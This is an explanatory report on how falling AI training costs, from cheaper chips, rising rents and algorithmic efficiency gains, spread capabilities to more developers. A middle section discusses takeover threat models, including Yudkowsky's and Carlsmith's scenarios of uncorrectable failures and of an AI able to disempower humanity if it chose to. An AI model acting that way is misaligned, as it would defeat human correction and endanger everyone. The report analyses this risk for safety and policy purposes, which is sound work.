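# How Falling Training Costs Spread AI Capabilities to More Actors

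## Why falling costs matter and the terms needed to discuss them

The cost of training an artificial intelligence (AI) model to a fixed level of performance falls from year to year. In 2017, a developer needed more than $1,000 of computing to train an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test set. By 2021, the same result cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives these figures along with an example from language models. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

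Repeating an AI result gets cheaper once somebody has reached it, although headlines usually concern the rising cost of the most expensive training runs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of these runs grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year from 2016 to the end of 2023. Leading developers spend that money to reach results that nobody has reached yet. How fast those results then get cheaper to repeat determines who else can build a system of a given ability, and how long after the first developer. This is good for almost everyone when the system is a translation tool, but the number of organisations able to build a system becomes a question of safety if it could help design a weapon or if its own makers could not reliably control it.

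### What training consists of and what it costs

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into output. The numbers start out random. In pre-training, the developer's computers run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words. Post-training then uses narrower material, such as good sample answers and problems with checkable solutions, to teach the model to follow instructions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

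A model's training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one multiplication or addition, used to train it. Pilz and colleagues name GPT-4, which OpenAI published in 2023, as the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the expert review on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

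Thousands of specialised chips do this work for weeks or months, and the developer pays mainly for them. Cottier and colleagues attribute 44% of the hardware and energy cost of leading models up to 2023 to AI chips, 29% to the rest of the servers, 17% to the network that joins the servers and about a tenth to electricity. Computation makes up most of the cost of the final training run, the single run that produces the released model, but a smaller share of development cost, which also includes experiments, failed runs, data and salaries. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined most closely, including GPT-4, research staff accounted for 29–49% of development cost (counting company shares as pay) and computing hardware for 47–64%. They put the compute for the whole of development at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.

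Even for the final run, two cost figures for the same model can differ twenty-fold depending on how the chips are counted. Cottier and colleagues count only the value the chips lose during the run, assuming a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. By this amortised measure, GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million, while buying the machines outright cost an estimated $800 million. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice the amortised ones on average. An actor (a company, state, research group or individual) that can rent chips faces the rental price. One that must own its machines, because no provider will serve it or because it wants secrecy, faces a cost much closer to the purchase price.

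### The cost identity

The cost of a final training run is the ratio of two quantities:

**cost of the final training run = FLOP required for the capability level ÷ FLOP per dollar**

A capability level is a fixed standard of performance, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Different models reach the same level at different dates and costs. Price-performance is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. For example, if a level requires 10^25 FLOP and a dollar buys 10^18, the training run costs $10 million. Doubling price-performance lowers the cost to $5 million. If better methods then cut the FLOP required to a quarter, the run costs $1.25 million.

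Each cause of falling costs changes the numerator or the denominator of this fraction. Cheaper and faster chips raise the denominator. Better algorithms, data and training methods lower the numerator, which is called software efficiency or algorithmic progress. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, also lowers the numerator, but only for actors that follow someone who has already trained such a model. The numerator shrinks at the catch-up rate, which is the factor by which the least training compute known to reach a given capability level falls each year.

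Pilz and colleagues write the same relation in reverse, from investment to performance. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h represents hardware price-performance. That budget yields a performance p = f_a(b), where f_a represents algorithmic efficiency. Combining these gives p = f_a(f_h(i)), and since both functions improve with time, the same money buys more performance each year. Fixing p and solving for i gives the cost identity, if we assume for simplicity that every dollar buys the same number of FLOP.

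Pilz and colleagues report that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and that the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At these rates, from 2017 to 2021 better hardware should have cut the training cost by a factor of about 4 and better algorithms by about 40, or 160 together. The recorded cost fell from over $1,000 to $5, a factor of at least 200. The estimate is fairly close for one based on two averages over different periods, and most of the fall came from better algorithms.

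The identity assumes that an actor has enough data, and engineers who can keep a large cluster of chips working. It covers only training, but a model that computes for longer before it answers shifts part of the cost of a hard result from training to use. It also leaves open what a benchmark score means in practice. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a direct measurement such as the error on test data, from capabilities, the things a model can do in the world. They argue that performance improves smoothly with compute, while a capability may emerge abruptly. A smooth fall in cost could therefore make little practical difference to a small developer for several years before making a large difference.

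### Three ways to hold a capability

The frontier is the highest capability reached by any model at a given date, and the public frontier counts only released models. Cottier and colleagues instead define frontier models as those among the ten with the most training compute at their release, so their trend tracks spending rather than ability. An actor can gain frontier abilities in two ways that are cheaper than training a frontier model.

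An actor that trains its own model pays the full cost in the identity, and nobody else can then monitor the model or switch it off.

An actor can also adapt a model that someone else has released. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. Whoever downloads an open-weight model pays nothing for the original training and comparatively little for fine-tuning, which is a short round of further training on examples they choose. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) pointed out that a growing number of people had the skills to fine-tune models, and that algorithmic progress was making fine-tuning cheaper even though many still could not afford initial training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models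 as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders, nobody can recall the weights after release, and users can remove the safeguards relatively easily. Stealing a closed model's weights gives an actor the same access without the developer's consent, and Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try it.

The remaining way is to use a model through a service, either in a finished product or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's machines. The developer keeps the weights and can charge, refuse requests or close the account. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the service, which reduces the developer's control but does not end it.

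Only training and adapting put a model outside its first developer's control. However, a customer can move from using a service to training a model by collecting the service's answers and distilling them into a new model. Falling costs directly affect actors that train their own models. They affect adaptation indirectly, because more organisations can afford to build a model and give it away.

Much of this spread is welcome. Pilz and colleagues expect it to widen the range of products, and they describe smaller language models from 2023 that beat GPT-4 in niches such as finance but trailed it in general. Individuals and research collectives have more varied interests than companies and may find uses that no company would pursue. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep patient records in-house. Outside researchers can examine the weights directly, and defenders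 of computer systems can use capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls open-weight models a powerful driver of innovation but concludes that developers should hold back any model they cannot release safely.

### From falling costs to more critical attempts

The case for treating cheap training as a catastrophic risk rests on four premises.

1. Some AI systems will be so capable that a serious failure in building or first using one could not be corrected afterwards. Building or first using such a system is a critical attempt.
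2. Each developer that reaches this level makes its own critical attempt, and one developer's success does not make the next developer's system safe.
3. The cost of reaching any given capability level falls over time.
4. As the cost falls, more developers reach the level.

If all four hold, the number of critical attempts grows as long as nothing stops developers from making them. Later sections use prices, compute records and release dates to test whether costs are falling and the number of capable actors is growing. The report assumes throughout that uncorrectable failures are possible and that every developer faces the problem anew.

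*AGI Ruin* (2022), by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an early version of the argument. Yudkowsky guesses, with no derivation, that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He wrote that if the most powerful actors all agreed to hold back, they would only delay the problem unless progress in chips and software stopped everywhere. He also argued that building a weak, safe system and stopping there would not help, because a later developer would build a strong one.

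The risk of an irreversible failure grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has the same independent probability p of failing irreversibly, the chance of at least one such failure in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 5%, the risk is 5% for one attempt, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. Real attempts would differ in risk and would not be independent. Developers who share a sound method would tend to succeed together, which lowers the total risk, while a late entrant with less money for testing might run a higher risk than the leader did.

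The most disputed point is whether a failure could be beyond correction. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) draws an analogy between artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far beyond human ability, and the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In November 1982 engineers sent the lander a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the program that aimed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom a commenter on *Irretrievability* quotes, had objected to the earlier argument on the grounds that developers will learn a great deal from trial and error with weaker systems. Yudkowsky does not deny that they will learn, but he doubts that they will learn enough. He and Christiano disagree about how well lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, and analogies with space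 probes cannot settle that.

Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) uses a sharper condition, under which a critical try occurs when an AI system could disempower all of humanity if it chose to, so that safety depends on the system's choices and no longer on its abilities. Such a try may be objectively safe, may go unnoticed, and may be followed by others. Carlsmith also thinks the condition can be avoided for any single AI system if power stays widely distributed and defences stay strong. This complicates a simple reading of the four premises, because several developers with comparable systems could check one another, and in that respect the spread of capability might help. But Carlsmith worries that if people need AI systems to restrain other AI systems, all of them together may hold the decisive advantage that no single one has.

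The assumption that every developer faces the problem anew is weaker if developers share what they know. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. A leading developer that shared its safety methods, or used its system to protect others, would make later attempts less dangerous. But keeping the model's details secret can slow rivals, which gives the leader a reason to share little.

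More actors may also become able to build such a system without more of them trying, if few want to. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) gives ordinary reasons to expect that some will want to, such as wanting a customised model or one to share with others. Somebody then has to test each new model for dangerous abilities, which takes time and money, and testers may not keep up. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that rules that apply above an absolute level of capability would come to cover more and more small actors, perhaps one day individual citizens.

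Misuse is a second reason for concern, and it does not depend on anyone losing control of an AI system. Cheaper training lets more people build a model to attack computer networks or design a pathogen, and when they can do so matters as much as how many can. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between a leading developer discovering a capability and many others reproducing it. During that period governments can prepare and developers can build defences, though Heim and Pilz warn that in biotechnology even a superior model may not be enough to defend against a weaker one.

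## What a unit of training compute costs

The length of that critical period depends partly on how fast computing gets cheaper. The cost identity expresses this as FLOP per dollar, which depends on a chip's hourly price and how much useful arithmetic the chip does in an hour.

### The price of an hour

Developers train most AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at once, and most of the money they spend on these chips goes to the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts the price of Nvidia's widely used H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. An owner who spreads the $26,000 evenly over a six-year working life has to earn back about 50 cents an hour, or 99 cents an hour over three years.

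Chips make up 44% of hardware and energy costs in Cottier and colleagues' breakdown. If that share still holds, hardware and energy together cost about $1.10 an hour when spread over six years, or $2.25 over three. These figures exclude buildings, staff, interest, idle hours and the owner's profit.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. The H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per second per watt, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, so a chip running at 10^15 FLOP per second draws about 700 watts. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 7 cents an hour before cooling. Power matters more because it limits how many chips an operator can run.

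No training run reaches a chip's peak speed. Chips wait for data from memory or from one another, and a large run may stop when a part fails. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It depends on the software, the model's design and the network between chips, so two actors who pay the same rent can get quite different amounts of training. A team at 20% utilisation pays twice as much per useful FLOP as one at 40%.

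### From an hour to a training run

Take one rented chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is roughly the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation it does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour. If the hour costs an illustrative $2, a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so that much compute costs:

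**2.1 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar ≈ $29 million**

Rents were higher in late 2026. An index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, a dollar buys 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP and the run costs $40 million. Cottier and colleagues also put the original run at $40 million, but theirs is an amortised figure, so the match is a coincidence. At that week's median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, the run costs $51 million.

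The spread between sellers is even wider. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, lists offers from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. The same run would cost $22 million at the lowest price and $102 million at the highest. Any single figure for the cost of a FLOP is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more, even before considering trends.

### How fast price-performance has grown

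Estimates of the growth in price-performance range from about 30% to 50% a year. Pilz and colleagues report a doubling every two years from 2006 to 2021, which is 41% a year. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024) gives the lower figure, which means a doubling about every 2.6 years.

In Epoch AI's more recent series, AI chip performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%) from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch adds up the peak performance of all AI chips sold, across 24 types, and divides by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sell more count for more.

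That interval reflects scatter among only twelve quarterly points, which do not lie on a smooth curve. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. Almost the whole trend comes from that one change of generation, and the first and last quarters alone imply growth of about 40%. A longer comparison gives some support to the higher number. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar. Over nine years that is again about 49% a year, although this compares only two hand-picked chips.

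The same data show that an existing chip gets just a little cheaper over time. After inflation, an H100 bought at the end of 2025 gave only 25% more performance per dollar than one bought in early 2023. Buyers gained mostly by switching to newer chips, which is possible only for actors that can obtain them.

Price-performance is also easy to confuse with speed. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports growth of 36% a year in 16-bit speed, without accounting for price. Under "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, chip speed doubles about every 13 months. An earlier Epoch AI review of GPU prices lists Huang's law beside an estimate that the price-performance of ordinary computer processors doubled every 2.3 years. A forecaster who uses Huang's law as the price-performance trend in the cost identity will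 expect costs to fall much too fast.

### Gains that cannot repeat

Some of the past improvement came from using shorter numbers. Computers store numbers as binary digits, or bits, and multiplying numbers with fewer bits takes less circuitry. Chip designers moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and 8-bit ones and added circuits designed to multiply them. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that such specialisation raised price-performance by up to a factor of ten beyond the doubling every two years.

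This source of improvement is finite, because training needs enough bits to record very small changes to each parameter. If the tenfold gain arrived over ten years, it would have added 26% a year to the trend during that time and nothing afterwards. A forecaster who extended the combined rate for another decade would then overstate FLOP per dollar by a factor of ten.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) compares all chips on 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves out the gain from shorter formats. Epoch AI's quarterly series multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same as before, so shorter numbers alone explain little of the 49%. The rest comes mostly from more transistors, better manufacturing and better chip design, which have continued for decades.

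Avoiding chipmakers' profit margins is another possible one-time saving. In late 2025 Google's TPU v6e, a chip it designed for its own use, gave 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. Most of that advantage may come from Epoch AI pricing Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's margin. An outside buyer who avoided that margin would save a lot of money.

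### Rents in 2025 and 2026

The price of using hardware can rise even as the hardware improves. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40%. Until late 2025, most people in the market had expected H100 rents to drop as Blackwell chips arrived.

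Demand came from AI agents that run for long periods, image and video generation, and companies running open-weight models, and supply could not keep up. Contract prices for the main types of memory chip were on course to reach four to five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of parts. Some operators then delayed or dropped new clusters, which made the shortage worse. Prices also jumped for data-centre space and the gas turbines that can power it. By the time SemiAnalysis wrote, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026.

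Rents kept rising through most of 2026, fastest for newer chips. From January, rents rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the Blackwell B200 and 35% for the H100, according to data from the firm Ornn in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

This removed much of the benefit of better hardware for renters. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius set its October prices at $4.50 an hour for the H100 and $9.50 for the Blackwell B300. At those prices, a customer gains from renting the B300 only if it does more than 2.1 times as much useful work per hour as the H100. SemiAnalysis had already found that some training jobs got the best value from H100s.

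GPU rental prices showed signs of falling in November 2026. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, in The Business Times, reports that an index for the B300 rose from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then slipped to $7.19 within weeks. That was still 58% more than a year earlier. The head of the firm behind the index attributed the fall to new US export rules, which left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese companies. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) relays a SemiAnalysis note that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents by up to 35%, though this is a second-hand account in a newsletter.

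Forecasts can treat a rise in rents as a delay in the fall of compute costs. If price-performance grows by 49% a year, the increase in H100 contract prices up to March 2026 cancels about ten months of progress. At 30% a year, it cancels about fifteen. The delay lasts only as long as prices stay high, because chips keep improving during a shortage, and rents could fall quickly once supply catches up. Epoch AI's quarterly series doesn't show how long that will take, because it tracks purchase prices and stops at the end of 2025, before the 2026 increase in rents.

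Lower prices also reach some developers later than others. A developer that owns its chips or signed a long contract in 2024 keeps paying the old price, while a newcomer pays the new one.

### Why the hourly price misstates access

Training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take one H100 about 14.6 million hours, or more than 1,600 years, at the speed assumed above. Finishing in 90 days would take about 6,750 H100s running together on a network fast enough for them to exchange results constantly. With 64 chips it would take 26 years, and even that many were hard to rent in early 2026, when half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had sold out.

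AI developers get large clusters in another market, where they reserve blocks of 50 megawatts or more for four or five years at a time. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300 chips. Price depends heavily on the length of the commitment. In the financial newsletter *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated yearly prices per megawatt from company disclosures. The last column below converts these into hourly prices per chip using SemiAnalysis's ratio. The conversion is rough because not all the contracts cover GB300s.

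| Way of getting the chips | Million dollars per megawatt per year | Approximate dollars per GB300-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Contract for three to six months | about 40 | 9.50 |
| Contract for three years | over 20 | over 4.75 |
| Contract for five years | 9.7–18.7 | 2.30–4.45 |
| Building, with the cost spread over five years | 8.6–11.4 | 2.05–2.70 |

An actor that rents chips for a single run pays two to four times as much per hour as one that commits for five years. Its total bill is still smaller, at $10 million to $20 million per megawatt, against roughly $50 million to $90 million for a five-year contract. The lowest prices per FLOP therefore go to those who can commit the most money, mostly companies already at the frontier.

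Buying chips requires even more money upfront. At the 2025 price, 6,750 H100s cost about $175 million, not including servers, networking or a building, although the buyer can reuse or resell the chips.

Smaller firms already face higher prices and longer commitments. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that customers renewing one-year H100 contracts in India face increases of 50–70%. An Indian cloud provider told Mint that its clients used to ask for contracts of 6 to 12 months, but some now sign for at least three years to protect themselves from shortages and further price rises. Many venture investors refuse to fund such commitments because the models change so quickly. A count of the actors who could pay $40 million for a training run will include some who could not get the chips at that price.

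### Hardware's share of the fall in cost

Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, so they are easiest to compare in doublings. At the rates Heim and Pilz give, hardware contributes half a doubling a year and better algorithms contribute one and a third, so hardware accounts for 27% of the yearly fall in cost. Using Epoch AI's 49% growth rate for hardware raises that share to 30%, and using Rahman's 30% lowers it to 22%. The rate for algorithms comes from image classifiers up to 2022, and a faster rate would reduce hardware's share.

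In a year of shortage, the share of the cost decline that comes from compute prices can be negative. The hourly rent for B300s was 58% higher in November 2026 than a year earlier. If algorithms improved at the image-classifier rate over that year, the cost of reaching a fixed capability level on rented B300s fell by about 37%, compared with 60% if rents had stayed constant.

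## How better software reduces the compute a capability needs

When chip rents rise, as they did in 2026, a training run gets cheaper only if it needs fewer FLOP. Better software reduces the FLOP needed every year, but estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 1.6-fold to 57-fold. A capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today costs about $14 million to train at the illustrative rent of $2 an hour. In two years, it would cost about $1.5 million if the FLOP needed fell threefold a year, $140,000 if they fell tenfold, and about $4,300, which a hobbyist could afford, if they fell 57-fold.

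### Effective compute and the catch-up rate

Researchers express a software improvement as the compute it saves. If a new training method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach what the old method reached with 10^25, its efficiency gain is 10. Effective compute combines this gain with the compute a developer actually uses:

**effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain**

A model trained with 10^25 FLOP using the new method matches one trained with 10^26 FLOP using the old method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write this gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) FLOP to match the old method at C FLOP. Most estimates assume that f(C) is the same at every C, so that a single number describes the improvement, but Gundlach and colleagues dispute this assumption.

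Leading developers use software gains to build more capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so a threefold annual software gain would raise effective compute at the frontier 15-fold a year. A follower can use the same software gain to reach an existing capability level with less compute, and the catch-up rate measures how much less.

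The two rates can differ a lot. A follower can distil the leader's model, which reduces the compute needed to reach the leader's level but does little to help anyone go beyond it. A follower also knows that the result is possible, and often has some idea of how the leader did it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025. Training compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Over the same period, the compute that major developers needed for a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold.

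The spread of a dangerous capability depends on the catch-up rate, because a newcomer only has to reach the level at which the system becomes dangerous, not beat the leader. The catch-up rate is also easier to measure. Measuring gains at the frontier would require knowing how well the methods of 2012 would have worked with today's compute, and nobody has run that experiment.

### Where the gains come from

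The biggest change in model architecture came in 2017, when the Transformer began to replace the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads text one word at a time. A Transformer compares all the words of a passage at once, which suits chips that do many multiplications in parallel. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain from the original translation experiments. The best earlier English-to-French model took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a Transformer matched or beat it with 3.3 × 10^18, or 23 times less. Many later models add a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each word.

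Developers also learned to divide compute better between model size and training text. Training a Transformer takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words and word fragments) it reads, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on less text. A 2020 rule made models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and the "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets, although many developers never published which rule they had followed.

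The quality of the training text may matter more than either. In 2019 GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025 developers of the best public datasets drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, though he thinks new architectures and training algorithms contributed more in 2025 than in 2022–2024.

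Post-training is the hardest source to measure, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. In estimates collected in 2026 by Anson Ho, who writes for an Epoch AI newsletter, a single post-training technique usually had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute, but they cost more to use.

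### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The simplest way to measure the catch-up rate is to fix a capability level, list the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line through their compute and release dates. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classifiers in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), using the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, as the fixed level. They found that by 2019 developers could match it with 44 times less compute, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

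In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu show that an easier or harder accuracy target could change Hernandez and Brown's estimate about tenfold. Early models can reach an easy target just by using more compute, which makes later software improvements look smaller. Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate, which Pilz and colleagues cite, is that the compute needed halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown thought their figure of 44 was probably too low because their trend starts when AlexNet reached the target, which leaves out the earlier progress that made the target reachable.

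In December 2025 Aaron Scher applied the method to language models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. He took training-compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For each index level he studied, from 5 to 60, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute required fell 16-fold a year, halving every three months. A mean that gave more weight to the levels with better data showed a 57-fold fall a year, halving about every two months.

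The individual lines fell by between twofold and 30,000-fold a year. The steepest, at an index level of 45, covers less than seven months of 2025 and starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and software could not have improved enough in a week to explain the difference.

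The method is also biased because it always picks the model with the lowest listed compute. If a database lists one model's compute as far too low, that model sets the trend. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave a reduction of about 200-fold a year, until he corrected such errors.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher. That works out to about a 40-fold reduction in training compute a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model that writes many more tokens per answer, and it costs more to use.

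### Shah's objections and two forecasts

Rohin Shah made the sharpest criticism of Scher's estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Shah wrote with Ho, Denain and colleagues, had estimated progress by a statistical method the same month. Shah suspected that two models drove Scher's result, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Many people think their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, any competent developer that later matched those models with less compute would appear to have made a software breakthrough. Shah wanted separate rates for catching up with wasteful developers and with efficient ones. He also thought Scher's method unreliable because its lines could give anything from a 1.2-fold to a more than 10^16-fold yearly fall in the compute needed, depending on which compute estimates one trusted.

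When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean dropped from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but he thought the mean had moved a lot for the loss of two data points, and he preferred the median. Models missing from the data may matter more. OpenAI's o1, which was left out because it had no good compute estimate, reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute.

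Shah gave other reasons to think the method overstates progress. Developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks, test questions end up in training data, and reasoning models shift compute from training to use. Scher thought the last point mattered little for catastrophic risk, because a determined attacker can afford even an expensive answer. Shah agreed with Scher that threefold a year was too low a figure for catching up.

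Scher and Shah then each forecast how much training compute a model would need to reach an index score of 65 a year after the release of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. That model came out on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 and took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that the least compute needed would be 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The two forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.6, although Scher and Shah disagreed about method.

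The date has passed, but the current index cannot show whether the forecasts were right, because its scale has changed. When Artificial Analysis published *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* in September 2026, the leading models scored 53. The top score at the end of the month was 58, so no model reached 65 on the new scale, although the best models of 2026 are far stronger than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Judging the forecasts would require testing small 2026 models on the 2025 version of the index and estimating their training compute.

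### Statistical models of compute and time

A statistical model can estimate how much performance improved at equal compute by using every model in a dataset, not just a few record-holders. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a little under a threefold reduction a year, and it became the standard figure. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The 2024 study left out post-training, which matters far more now than it did in 2023.

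Ho, Denain and colleagues use newer models and a common scale that combines many benchmarks. They assume a model's score is k × log(training compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of its software. They estimate k from models that have similar software but differ in size, then calculate b for all models and measure how fast b rises.

The weak point is k, the number of points gained from ten times the compute. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points and better software adds 8 points a year at equal compute. A year of software progress is then equivalent to 10^(8/10), or about 6 times the compute. If ten times the compute adds only 5 points, the same software progress is equivalent to 10^(8/5), or about 40 times the compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues had just 12 models for estimating k, all from three generations of Meta's Llama. Their main estimate is that the compute needed falls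 sixfold a year, halving every 4.6 months, but the intervals for different model families run from twofold to 50-fold. A simpler regression gave 20-fold. Fitting lines as Scher did gave a central estimate of tenfold, with individual values from twofold to 400-fold.

They also tried to exclude distilled models. Scher objects that followers will distil whenever they can, so a catch-up rate should include the compute this saves. That is a good reason to include distilled models when estimating how far a capability will spread, although public information often does not show which models are distilled.

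The 2024 study of 231 models also assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias its estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. He and two co-authors estimate threefold growth a year, with an interval of twofold to 40-fold.

Mertens and colleagues avoid this assumption by estimating a separate effect for each major developer. They express the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress common to all developers raised it by 0.69 at equal compute, the same effect as using 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times the compute. If the two periods are about 19 months apart, that is about 3.5-fold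 a year.

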